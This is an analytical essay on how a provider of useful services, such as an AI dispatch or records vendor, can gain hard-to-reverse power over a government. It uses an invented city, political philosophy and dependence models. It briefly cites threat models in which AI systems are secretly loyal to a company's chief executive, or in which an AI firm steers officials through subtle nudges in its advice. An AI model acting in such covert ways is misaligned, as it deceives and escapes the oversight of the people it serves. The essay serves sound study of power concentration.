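# Detecting dangerous concentrations of power that grow out of beneficial services

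## What does it mean to gain power by providing a good service?

Private organisations have long run some of the services that societies rely on. Companies have supplied water, railways and telephones, foundations pay for vaccines, and software firms now store governments' files. Most of these organisations never became a political problem, but a few did. Mining companies came to own the towns their workers lived in, and chartered trading companies came to govern territory. Political scientists and, more recently, AI policy researchers have tried to work out how a provider (the company, foundation or other private body that supplies the service) goes from being useful to being impossible to refuse, sometimes without harming anyone. The practical problem for a government is to notice this change in time to act.

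Larkford is an invented city of 300,000 people. Its records sit in three databases that can't exchange files, residents wait six weeks for advice on benefits, and its emergency dispatch software crashes about once a month. A provider offers to take over the records for half of what the city spends on them. It does the job well, so two years later the council also puts it in charge of benefits advice, and then dispatch. Residents now get advice in a minute, in any language, ambulances arrive two minutes sooner, and the city cuts its property tax.

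Other changes happen without anyone putting them on an agenda. The records clerks retire and the city doesn't replace them. The local college closes its course for dispatchers because no students apply. Two rival vendors stop bidding for Larkford's contracts. The reporter covering the benefits office moves to another beat because the office no longer has a queue to write about.

In the tenth year, the provider asks the city to pay 40% more and drop a plan for an outside audit of the dispatch system. The city's lawyer tells the council that it is free to say no. The council signs after the head of emergency services tells it that, without the provider, nobody could dispatch ambulances reliably for about eighteen months.

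*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration then means that one actor or a small group comes to hold a growing share of that ability. The provider has gained power in this sense, because the council wanted to resist and the provider still got its terms. It could do so because of Larkford's dependence, meaning that the city needs a service it cannot replace in a tolerable time or at a tolerable cost. The replacement time, which is how long the city would take to restore the service if the provider withdrew, is eighteen months, and for ambulances even a day is too long.

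Larkford still has every legal right it had in the first year, but it has lost state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including the staff, knowledge, money and information this takes. The clerks and dispatchers are gone, as are the people who understood the old systems well enough to write a tender for new ones. Citizens can also lose civic capacity, which is their ability to understand, criticise, organise against and replace those who hold power over them. Larkford's residents can still vote the council out, but the next council would face the same eighteen months, and a resident who wanted to understand the contract would quite likely start by asking the provider's advice service.

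The provider's size alone did not cause this. With the same provider and nearly the same contracts, Larkford could have kept a crew of twelve dispatchers who ran the room by hand one weekend a month, held its records in a format any vendor could read, and paid a second firm to handle a fifth of the calls. When the provider asked for 40% more, the council could then have refused and turned to the second firm. This is benign scale, in which a provider is large but users and the state can still refuse, replace and overrule it. In year nine, neither a resident calling an ambulance nor an accountant who looked only at cost and response times could have told the two versions of Larkford apart.

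The setting is plausible enough. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of 911 centers in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcribing and translating calls. The 42% includes centers that are still evaluating a product and so don't depend on it yet.

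The tenth-year problem has a real British parallel, involving radios instead of AI. After an investigation that began in October 2021, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, found that the emergency services had to keep using Airwave, Motorola's radio network, because there was no other provider. Motorola could therefore charge the Home Office, which negotiates for them, prices well above competitive levels, as the CMA explained in its *Mobile Radio Network Services Market Investigation Order 2023*. The CMA capped the price in July 2023, and Motorola appealed and lost. A state that cannot replace a provider may therefore still be able to overrule it, as Britain did on Airwave's price, whereas Larkford's council could do neither.

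### Three routes to power

People usually picture concentrated power as something that somebody seizes, which can take very few people. Just 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to work on. Hadshar worries that AI could let even fewer people seize power, for instance if a company built military AI systems that were secretly loyal to its chief executive.

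Firms and rich individuals can also buy power through campaign donations, lobbying or, where the law is weak, bribes.

Larkford's provider gained its power through the council's own contracts, without using force or paying councillors. The closest academic term for this is "institutional business power". *Institutional Sources of Business Power* (Busemeyer and Thelen, 2020) distinguishes it from two already recognised sources of power: direct lobbying, and the privileged position business enjoys in any capitalist economy. Institutional power arises when a state delegates public functions to private firms. Over the years the arrangement becomes hard to reverse, and the state comes to need the firms' continued commitment more than the firms need the state. The paper's evidence comes from education in Germany, Sweden and the United States, but the same mechanism is at work in Larkford's ambulance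 service.

Users add to a provider's power. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Pepper Culpepper* summarises research in which Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen found that policymakers defer to large technology platforms because of consumers' tacit allegiance, not because of donations or threats to take investment elsewhere. A Larkford councillor who votes to expel the provider has to face voters who like getting their advice in a minute. The councillor's caution is a response to those voters, though outsiders may mistake it for corruption.

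Real cases mix these routes. A provider that a government can't do without may also lobby. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, an AI company supplies a government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The company's executives could seize control outright, but they don't need to because they already steer the council's decisions through small nudges in risk assessments and recommendations.

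Power gained through a welcome service is hard to detect because the institutions that guard against abuses of power mostly respond to specific events. Courts need an injured party, and nobody in Larkford was worse off in the first nine years. The city did lose the option of doing without the provider, but people don't file complaints about losing an option they weren't using. Police need an offence, but the council awarded its contracts lawfully and the provider fulfilled them. Newspapers and voters need at least a particular vote to point to, and none stood out because each renewal was sensible given what the city had left by then. The retirements and the closure of the college course probably affected the outcome more than any vote did, and nobody involved in them thought they were deciding who would run Larkford.

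*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same condition for organisations in general. An organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI system and its physical access to the machines, and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper proposes testing whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, and gives little weight to a formal right to withdraw. It also treats losing the ability to reverse the delegation as avoidable. Its remedies are independent fallback systems, human experts kept on staff, and rehearsed transitions, which are roughly what the second version of Larkford was paying for.

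### Where AI comes in

A single AI provider can take on records, advice and dispatch together, including the work that calls for judgement. This is one reason an old worry about contractors has become a debate about who will hold power at all. Much of that debate concerns extreme cases. Stead and Hobbs say extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts. The first is acquisition, in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough economic, political or military power, or enough power over what people know and believe. The second is disempowerment, in which the actor uses that power to "severely disempower a majority of people". The third is entrenchment, which produces "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

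Useful services appear in all three. Under acquisition, Stead and Hobbs imagine a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all the economic benefit. Under disempowerment, they describe a firm that dictates terms and resists regulation because governments and critical systems depend on its services. Under entrenchment, they list technological dependency, which arises when AI becomes essential to a society or the alternatives to it disappear.

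Read as a sequence, though, these parts fit a coup better than Larkford. Stead and Hobbs hold that AI-derived power has to be exercised before it does harm. In Larkford, the entrenchment came first. By year six, say, the city could no longer leave, and the provider had not yet asked for anything. A government that waited for somebody to use the power would not start looking until year ten. (Whether unused power is already a wrong is a dispute about domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere.) One captured city also falls very far short of a disempowered majority. The definition describes the final outcome, and a government that hopes to reverse course needs to recognise much earlier stages.

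In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, notes published in 2025, Hadshar sorts the possibilities along spectra, including one from AI systems holding the power to humans holding it and another from power-seeking to emergent. Concentration is power-seeking to the extent that some actor is consciously trying to bring it about, and emergent to the extent that the system as a whole produces it without anyone planning it. She thinks this distinction matters more than whether the change is sudden or gradual, and her examples show that a deliberate change can be slow and an unplanned one fast. A cabal of politicians could deliberately dismantle a democracy over ten years. Or companies racing each other could release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, and unintentionally disempower most people within months. Hadshar admits that the distinction is messy, and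 she doubts that emergent concentration is obviously less bad.

Power gained through a welcomed service grows gradually, but it can be planned, unplanned or somewhere in between. Larkford's provider may have bid low in the first year because it foresaw that the city would depend on it by the tenth, or a new finance director may have only noticed in year nine that the city had no alternative provider. City hall would have seen the same invoices in both cases, so intent is a poor thing to search for. An inspector could at least check what options the city still has.

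*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how people could lose power gradually and without anyone planning it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people, which is less visible. A state that needs taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep its population educated and more or less willing. If AI does the work, that dependence fades, and deliberate steering weakens with it, because people whose labour nobody needs have less bargaining power. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively. The damage also spreads, since economic power buys political influence, which brings in more economic power. None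 of this requires a sudden leap in AI or a plot, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could end with humanity permanently unable to command resources or influence events.

Well before that end, there is a stage they call relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy, or perhaps grow wealthier, while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. The growth hides the shift. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar described a political version in which elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, voters pick whoever promises the best handouts, and a small group settles foreign policy and investment. People go along with it because they are getting rich. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a mechanism that Larkford's clerks would recognise: each cycle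 of decisions that bypasses people leaves institutions less able to exercise judgement the next time, until citizens have little beyond their votes and formal authority.

Gradual disempowerment overlaps with power concentration, but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could leave AI systems in charge and no human with any power. Power concentration, as 80,000 Hours uses the term, always leaves some people with power. A provider with owners and a chief executive therefore fits under power concentration, at least at first.

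The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds these scenarios too smooth, because their feedback only makes matters worse and societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the history of technology, people have often organised, fought over an invention and changed its course. This is a good objection to any claim that the slide is inevitable, but it has less force when people like the service. People need a grievance before they oppose a provider, and Larkford's residents had none until the tenth year, by which time opposition had become very difficult. 80,000 Hours makes a hopeful point close to Jedlička's, that those who have power today, including voters and the press, will try very hard to keep it, provided they can tell what is going on.

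### Two ways to be wrong

A government that tries to judge whether a beneficial service is creating a dangerous concentration of power can miss a real loss of control, as Larkford did, or obstruct a service that only does good.

The second mistake, rejecting a benign provider, also harms people. Suppose the council had read some alarming history in the first year and turned the provider away. Residents would still wait six weeks for advice on benefits they may need this week, and some people would die because their ambulance arrived two minutes later than it could have. This harm would be needless if the provider would have stayed benign, but nobody could ever prove whether it would have.

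The mistakes differ in how easily a city can undo them. If Larkford refuses a good provider this year, it can hire it the next, though it will have lost a year of the benefits. Once it has let its dispatchers go, it needs eighteen months, and probably the provider's cooperation, to run dispatch itself again. That is a reason to lean towards caution where a service is essential and slow to rebuild. However, the council gets monthly figures on savings and response times, which all favour the provider, and nobody in Larkford ever measured how long the city could run dispatch on its own. A council that relies only on its data will nearly always miss the loss of that ability.

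Precautions against concentrated power can also give power to the wrong people. Closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to grab power but, as 80,000 Hours warns, easier for government officials to do so. Similarly, a mayor who may block any provider that looks too useful could use that authority to punish providers that support the other party.

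## If people are better off, what is the objection?

For nine years Larkford's provider gave residents a better service for less money. Some philosophers would say the city was already in a bad position by year six, however well the ambulances ran. Others would say a city with faster ambulances and lower taxes has nothing to object to until somebody gets hurt. Which view is right affects what a government should look for and how much good service it should give up to avoid the danger.

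### The kindly master

The oldest argument that good treatment isn't enough comes from Rome. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit gave the example of a slave whose gentle master lets him do more or less as he pleases. Pettit explained that the Romans still thought such a slave unfree, because he had a master. The slave can do as he pleases only while the master is willing. Philosophers who take this view call themselves republicans, after the Roman Republic.

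In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines the wrong more exactly as domination. Somebody dominates a person in a choice by having the power to interfere with it more or less at will, even if they never do. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for speaking for or against the government but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers have some latitude, but only because the employer allows it.

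Pettit is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection in these when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Domination also comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a provider can have too much power over a city without having total power.

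It is harder than it looks to say whether Larkford's provider dominated anyone. At worst it would have stopped supplying a service, and refusing to help someone isn't usually interference. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Pettit's critic Kolodny (2025) imagines a society where drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to black ones. He finds this objectionable, but doesn't think the drivers interfere with anyone's choice.

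John Locke thought that need could change this. In his *First Treatise of Government* he wrote that withholding relief from a man in need to make him a vassal is no more just than holding a dagger to his throat. If a grocer turns a customer away, she can go to another grocer. Larkford had no other provider, so by planning an audit it risked eighteen months without reliable dispatch. That risk acted as a threatened penalty, which is on Pettit's list.

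Pettit holds that somebody who doesn't know they have the means to interfere doesn't yet have the power to. On this view, if the provider's finance director noticed only in year nine that the city had no alternative, nobody dominated Larkford in year six, although the city was likely to be dominated later. This gives governments another reason to look for leverage whether or not anyone has noticed it.

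### Private government and mild despotism

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied the republican idea to the workplace in lectures at Princeton in 2015. She argued that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is a private government when the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. In her view, most American workplaces are private governments, and good pay doesn't change this. In the early twentieth century, Ford paid its famous five dollars a day only to workers who met conditions such as keeping a clean home and not drinking, and its inspectors made unannounced visits to check.

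Anderson also called employers "communist dictators", because a firm owns all its equipment and plans its work from the top. The economist Tyler Cowen, who commented on the lectures at Princeton, suggested in *My Tanner lecture comment on Elizabeth Anderson* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) that this might be deliberate hyperbole. Anderson accepts that firms can't jail anyone and are usually easier to leave than a country.

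She contrasts employees with shopkeepers. A baker who sells a loaf stays independent of the customer, but an employee can't separate herself from the labour she sells, so whoever buys it gains command over her. Larkford was a buyer, and buying a service doesn't usually put the buyer under the seller's command. But by year ten the provider had something like an employer's power, because it decided whether the city could audit its own emergency dispatch, and nobody in the city had a say in the provider's decisions.

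Pettit and Anderson object to what the powerful could do to people, but the French political thinker Tocqueville worried more about what people become when somebody does everything for them. In *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", which would supply people's needs, manage their main concerns and keep them in permanent childhood. He had an elected, centralised state in mind, but he didn't think elections would help much, because people who have stopped running their own small affairs soon become unable to choose good rulers. He was even inclined to think freedom mattered more in small affairs than in great ones, since the small ones come up every day.

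Tocqueville only partly supports critics of big companies. He hoped that commercial and manufacturing associations, along with a free press and the courts, would protect people against the state, because no government could quietly crush a large association. But he also thought the worst arrangement would be to give the concentrated powers of government to a person or body that answered to nobody. A provider that a city can't replace is closer to that arrangement than a council that faces elections.

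His prediction about character is hard to test. A Larkford resident who no longer has to chase the benefits office might become passive, or might use the time to organise tenants. But if people do become passive, they get worse at looking after their own interests, and even someone who cares only about their well-being should count that as a harm.

### The case for leaving well alone

Welfarists think that power matters only through its effects on people's lives. They can explain what is wrong with having a kindly master without appealing to domination. Masters die, go bankrupt or lose their tempers, and a slave who knows this lives in fear. Without the fear, the humiliation and any chance of ill-treatment, it is much less obvious that anything bad remains. If Larkford had turned its provider away, residents would also have missed years of better service, to preserve a freedom that the council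 might never need.

Pettit replies by distinguishing the chance that somebody will interfere from living under their power. We should worry less about interference as it becomes less likely, but he thinks the power remains objectionable however unlikely its use. His example is Nora and Torvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald might be entirely well-meaning, and might even regret the control that the law gives him over his wife, but a republican would still want the law changed. It seems to be a matter of intuition whether anything objectionable remains when the chance of interference is zero. With a real provider the chance is never zero, so a government can act without settling that question.

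In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) proposes as a compromise that a benevolent master may hardly reduce how much freedom a slave has but does make that freedom less valuable.

Welfarists need to be careful about what they count as welfare. A prisoner doesn't become free by learning to want only what the warden wants, an argument IEET's *Freedom* recounts in discussing Pettit's work. He probably isn't doing well either, even if he says he is content. Satisfaction ratings deserve similar suspicion when they come from residents who have forgotten that anyone else could run the service.

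Libertarians hold that if people voluntarily trade what they rightfully own, the result is legitimate even if one party ends up much richer or more influential. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A million fans each choose to pay the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up with $250,000, and Nozick asks who could complain, since the fans gave him the money freely. Larkford's provider could similarly argue that it made an offer, the council accepted, and the council was legally free to decline each renewal.

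Some go further and argue that competing private governments could serve people better than states do, because they could lose residents by governing badly. A state keeps most of its citizens however well it governs. Nozick himself wanted a minimal state. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes, he thought it could be a framework for many different communities, so people who disliked the rules of one could try another.

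The argument is strong where people have several good options and can switch between them easily. Anderson answers that competition can make rulers milder without freeing anyone. If citizens of communist Eastern Europe had been free to move to any other country behind the Iron Curtain, their dictators might have become milder, but they would still have lived under dictatorship. The original argument also depends on competitors staying in business, and Larkford's two rival vendors had stopped bidding.

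### Does the state fail the same test?

Nozick also turned the example of the slave against democracy. *The Tale of the Slave* (Nozick, 1974) starts with a slave at the mercy of a brutal master and improves his position step by step. The master comes to beat him only for breaking stated rules, and later divides things among all his slaves according to need and merit. By the last step, 10,000 other people make the decisions by vote and the slave votes with them, though his vote matters only if they are exactly tied. Nozick asks at which step he stopped being a slave. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) interprets the tale as showing that having a say doesn't help him much, because only the majority's decision counts. If a gentle master is objectionable, then a generous state looks worse than a software provider, since a citizen can't cancel her state the way she can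 cancel a software subscription.

Kolodny made a more general version of this criticism in his 2023 book, *The Pecking Order*. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, he argued, then domination is everywhere, because other people could always band together against you. The state can't protect you from this, because somebody has to keep the state in check. If the people as a whole do that, they dominate you, because nobody keeps them in check.

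Pettit answers that a power somebody has is different from one they might come to have. Neighbours who haven't organised can't yet do anything to you as a group, and you should worry about them only to the extent that they are likely to organise. He compares the people as a whole to drivers. Drivers avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a plan for attacking cyclists together. Similarly, voters have procedures for choosing and challenging a government but none for persecuting a particular person.

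On Pettit's account, the state can avoid dominating its citizens if they are free to leave, if it has to treat like cases alike, and if elections, courts and protest limit the laws it can impose. Someone who loses out under such a system, say because the government builds a prison near her house, should have good reason to think that the decision was bad luck and didn't depend on anyone's ill will.

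This answer shows only that a state could in principle be powerful without dominating anyone. Pettit says his sketch isn't meant to show that any actual state does this. A republican therefore can't assume that taking a service back from a provider will reduce domination. A provider that faces auditors, courts and two serious rivals may well have less unchecked power over residents than a city government whose ruling party never loses an election.

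Kolodny thinks that talk of domination conflates two worries, one about invasion and one about social hierarchy. On his view, people have a claim not to be anyone's inferior, and only another person can be their superior. A complaint about hierarchy in Larkford would therefore have to concern the provider's executives, not the company. He also thinks hierarchy is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, so whether the city could leave matters on his view too.

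### Did everyone agree to the result?

Even if each exchange is fair, it doesn't obviously follow that people have agreed to their combined result. Nozick thought they didn't need to. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagined a country where workers can choose between public and private employers. Private wages are higher, so more and more workers move, until perhaps the public sector disappears. Nozick found it very implausible that workers already in private jobs, who may not even have noticed the change, would suddenly become exploited.

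Something similar could happen to Larkford's old benefits office. Suppose it can stay open only while at least 30,000 residents use it. Each resident who switches to the provider saves time worth $50 a year, but if the office closes, every resident loses a fallback worth $80 a year to them. No single switch is likely to close the office, so everyone switches, the office closes, and each resident ends up $30 a year worse off. They all agreed to use a better service, but nobody asked them whether to give up the fallback, and they would have had good reason to refuse. If the fallback had been worth only $20 a year, giving it up would have made sense, but the provider's user numbers would have been the same.

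A libertarian can answer that nobody owed it to the residents to keep the old office open, and that no neighbour wronged them by switching. That seems right, but as Pettit argues, people sometimes have a complaint even when nobody is to blame. He says they should take it to the state because the state can put things right. He also points out that people who jointly keep a despotic regime going, by paying its taxes and obeying its laws, may have no way to stop together. Each Larkford resident can stop using the provider's advice service, but that won't reopen the office.

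The council decided on each service separately on everyone's behalf, but never voted on whether to rely permanently on a single provider for all of them. Anderson adds that consenting to one option doesn't justify the set of options on offer. Under the old legal rule of coverture, a married woman couldn't own property or make contracts in her own name. If couples had been free to divorce and negotiate exceptions, a few women would have benefited, but most would still have been bargaining from a starting point that gave husbands nearly everything.

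### What nine good years prove

The provider could still point to its good record, but that record is weaker evidence if the provider earned it while the city could still dismiss it. Suppose the council initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the provider is an opportunist who will exploit the city as soon as it can. An honest provider would serve the city well for nine years, but so would a patient opportunist, so after nine good years the council should still put the chance at 20%. If an opportunist had a 5% chance of revealing itself each year, nine years without that happening would lower the figure to about 14%.

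A provider's good conduct is better evidence after the city has lost its alternatives, because by then an opportunist has something to gain from behaving badly. Larkford had about four such years before the demand in year ten. Even these years prove little if the provider hadn't yet noticed its leverage. Providers also change owners and managers, and the new ones may take a different view of what the contract allows.

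### The ability to correct a provider

A welfarist and a republican may never agree about the kindly master, but both should want to know whether a city could still correct a provider that turned bad. The welfarist can estimate what that ability is worth in money. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the provider turns bad, and each month of bad service costs residents $2 million. Residents would lose $36 million if the city needed eighteen months to replace the provider, but only $4 million if it needed two. Being able to replace the provider in two months is then worth 5% of the $32 million difference, or $1.6 million a year, and the welfarist should pay for a fallback that costs less than that.

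The republican wants the same fallback because a provider can't do much to punish the city for an audit if the city can replace it in two months. A libertarian who relies on people's freedom to leave should want it too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. People could stay prosperous and still permanently lose their influence over the future. Handing over decisions doesn't by itself amount to that loss as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace whoever or whatever decides for them, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

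The two would still disagree about how much to spend. A republican might pay more than $1.6 million a year, because the fallback also ends the city's dependence on the provider's goodwill. A welfarist who thought the risk was closer to 1% would pay no more than $320,000, and might let the last dispatchers go.

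## How does a useful service become power over its users?

When a city lets its last dispatchers go, its provider gains power over it, even if the provider does nothing. This is because, as the sociologist Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He measured power by how much resistance A could overcome if it tried, so A can hold power for years without using it, though Pettit would add that A has to know about it. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, but Emerson gave no exact formula.

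Larkford's residents needed ambulances as much in year ten as in year one, but by year ten it was harder to get them from anyone else.

By the same rule, the city has power over the provider, which depends on it for revenue. Emerson gave the example of two children who have only each other to play with, and so take turns. Then a third child moves in and befriends just one of them. Emerson predicted that the child with two playmates would slowly start getting his way, without any of the children necessarily understanding why. If Larkford's provider signs up thirty other cities, it needs Larkford less and gains power over the city, even if nothing in Larkford has changed.

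Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable because the weaker side has four ways to even them out. It can want the service less, find another source, give the stronger side something it values (such as status), or join forces with others in the same position. Larkford can't want ambulances less, but it could try the other three. Emerson also noted that the weaker side may instead change its values so that giving in hurts less, which doesn't restore the balance. A council might decide it never needed an audit, for example, but it would be just as exposed to the next demand.

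### The first contract

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how countries turn trade into political power and explained how a good deal creates dependence. One of his main cases was Nazi Germany, which bought southeastern Europe's farm exports, often at more than the world price. By 1938, Germany accounted for over half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's.

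Bulgaria's exporters did well out of trade with Germany, and Hirschman saw that benefit as the source of Germany's influence. The more a country gains from trading with a partner, the more the partner can threaten to take away. The threat is stronger if finding new partners would be slow and painful, and if the country's own exporters will lobby to keep the old one happy. Germany also had an army, so trade can't explain all of its influence. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies Hirschman's idea to the chips and refined minerals that AI needs, where a government may threaten to withhold an export licence.

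On this account, a city can't benefit from a service without some dependence, because the provider's leverage comes from the service being useful. The city can make the dependence easier to reverse, for instance by insisting on records that any vendor can read. The best time to ask for this is before the first contract, when several firms want the work, though the council has the least reason to worry about dependence then.

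Once the city has signed, its bargaining position changes, even if it chose well. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, explains this with a company that orders a custom-built machine. Many manufacturers might compete for the order, but once one has started building, it can probably finish the machine more cheaply than anyone else, and the machine is probably worth more to this buyer than to any other. The two sides now depend on each other, and because no contract covers every eventuality, they have to bargain over whatever theirs left out.

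Larkford's provider spent its first years learning the oddities of the city's records. A rival would have to learn them too and include the cost in its bid. After losing a couple of times, it would reasonably stop bidding, even though the provider had done nothing to drive it away. If the city gave a second firm some of the calls, at least one rival would stay familiar with the work.

Alternatives to a supplier can disappear even when the raw materials are widely available. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, occurs in small amounts in ordinary aluminium ores, yet Akimitsu reports that one country produces almost all of the world's supply. Other countries have the ore but not the plants to extract gallium from it. Industrial policy could help them build plants, but a country that starts building after its supply has stopped will still have to wait for the plant to be finished.

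### Who leaves first

Customers can discipline a provider by exit (leaving it) or by voice (complaining and organising to change it). Hirschman introduced these terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), partly to explain why Nigeria's railway performed badly despite competition from trucks, including for peanuts carried some 800 miles from the north to the ports. An economist might expect this competition to force the railway to improve.

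Hirschman thought competition from trucks reduced the pressure on the railway to improve. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained most about bad service, moved their goods to trucks. The railway could tolerate losing their business because the government covered its losses, and the remaining customers put less pressure on it.

Larkford's old benefits office could have declined in the same way. If it had stayed open for a year alongside the provider's service, charities and confident residents, the ones who write to councillors, would probably have switched first. The office would then have had fewer users and fewer complaints, and the council might have concluded that nobody would miss it. A council that tracks who leaves, as well as how many, could tell whether people don't need an office or whether it has lost the users who would defend it.

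When the office closes, exit becomes harder for everyone, which should make voice stronger. A lawyer who can't take her business elsewhere has a strong reason to complain, and the improvements she wins also help people who never complain. Hirschman saw this as an advantage of having no competition, but it disappears if the lawyer can pay for a private adviser. He described "lazy" monopolies that benefit from losing their most demanding customers, because the remaining ones are easier to serve badly. A provider may therefore face less pressure when a few influential people can leave than when nobody can.

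### What people forget

The city then loses the ability to do the work itself. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls one version of this "capacity dissolution". Reports and decisions keep arriving, and may get better, while people lose the ability to explain, challenge or correct them. Each task that a machine does well gives people one less chance to practise. When something goes wrong, the people who have to step in may not have used their judgment for years.

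Yao's argument is conceptual and contains no measurements. Yao asks whether people would still need to learn anything if an AI carried out every task flawlessly, and answers that somebody would still have to choose the goals, give reasons for decisions and be able to refuse the system. The argument doesn't require a city to preserve every skill. It does no harm, for example, that hardly anyone can use logarithm tables now.

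Some of the best-known evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them comes from doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

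That is a large fall for three months, and the AI may not have caused all of it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, lower than their rate before it was introduced. Since these tools usually raise detection, something besides the doctors' skill probably changed too.

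*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) found that some flying skills last much better than others. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. If dispatchers are similar, they might remember how to use the radio long after they have lost the ability to keep track of twenty ambulances from memory, and a drill that tested only radio use would be falsely reassuring.

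Both studies followed people who were still doing their jobs. A doctor whose attention has slipped might recover it after a few weeks without AI, but when a clerk retires, her employer loses what she knows. Larkford could slow both kinds of loss by running regular manual drills and hiring new staff before experienced staff leave.

Once a city's staff no longer know how to do the work, they also find it harder to judge how well the provider does it. A dispatcher on the city's payroll would have known that calls from one estate kept going to the wrong depot. When the provider runs the dispatch room, its engineers see this first, and the council finds out only if they decide to tell it. The council also can't tell whether a 40% price rise reflects higher costs.

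Companies sometimes withhold information that matters to the public. Zingales describes how DuPont contaminated the water supply near its West Virginia plant and delayed liability for more than 30 years, partly by invoking trade secret law. A contract can give the city a right to see the provider's logs and costs, but the city also needs someone who can understand them. Yao similarly argues that a formally transparent system can still fail the public if people can't use its explanations.

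### What the provider can ask for

An invented example shows how a provider gains bargaining power as its customer forgets how to do the work. An agency pays a provider $10 million a year to run its payments system, on five-year contracts. The agency's in-house capability falls by 8% each year, so after ten years it has about 43% of what it started with (0.92^10 ≈ 0.43).

Suppose that to take the system back, the agency would need four months to move its data and test the software, even if nobody had forgotten anything. After that, hiring and training restore four percentage points of capability a month. In year ten the agency has about 57 points to make up, so its replacement time is 4 + 57/4, or roughly 18 months. Until it finishes, stopgaps and mistakes cost it $1 million a month on top of its usual spending.

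Leaving the provider in year ten would therefore cost about $18 million. Over a five-year contract, the agency would find it cheaper to accept any price rise of less than $3.6 million a year than to leave. The table gives the same calculation for other years.

| Years since the handover | Capability left | Replacement time | Highest price rise worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 months | $0.8 million a year (8%) |
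| 3 | 78% | 9.5 months | $1.9 million a year (19%) |
| 5 | 66% | 12.5 months | $2.5 million a year (25%) |
| 10 | 43% | 18 months | $3.6 million a year (36%) |
| 15 | 29% | 22 months | $4.4 million a year (44%) |

The last column shows the most the provider could get, and it might get much less. If the agency were its biggest customer, the provider would also lose heavily from a break. If the two sides split the difference in year ten, the price would rise by 18%.

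Suppose regular drills kept the loss of capability to 2% a year. After ten years the agency would still have 82% of its capability, could take the system back in under nine months, and shouldn't accept a price rise of more than about $1.7 million a year. That limit is $1.9 million lower than it would be without the drills, though the agency would have to pay for them for years before it saved anything.

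Real capability is unlikely to decline this smoothly. If only one engineer understands how the old system calculates pensions, the replacement time jumps on the day she retires.

Price may also be the wrong thing to watch. Akimitsu argues that a more expensive input often barely changes the cost of the finished product, because it is a small part of that cost. The bigger danger is losing the input altogether. If the invented agency pays out $2 billion a year in benefits, an extra $3.6 million is less than 0.2% of that, and no minister would dispute it, but eighteen months of late pensions could end a minister's career. A provider in this position can ask for things other than money, as Larkford's did when it wanted the audit dropped.

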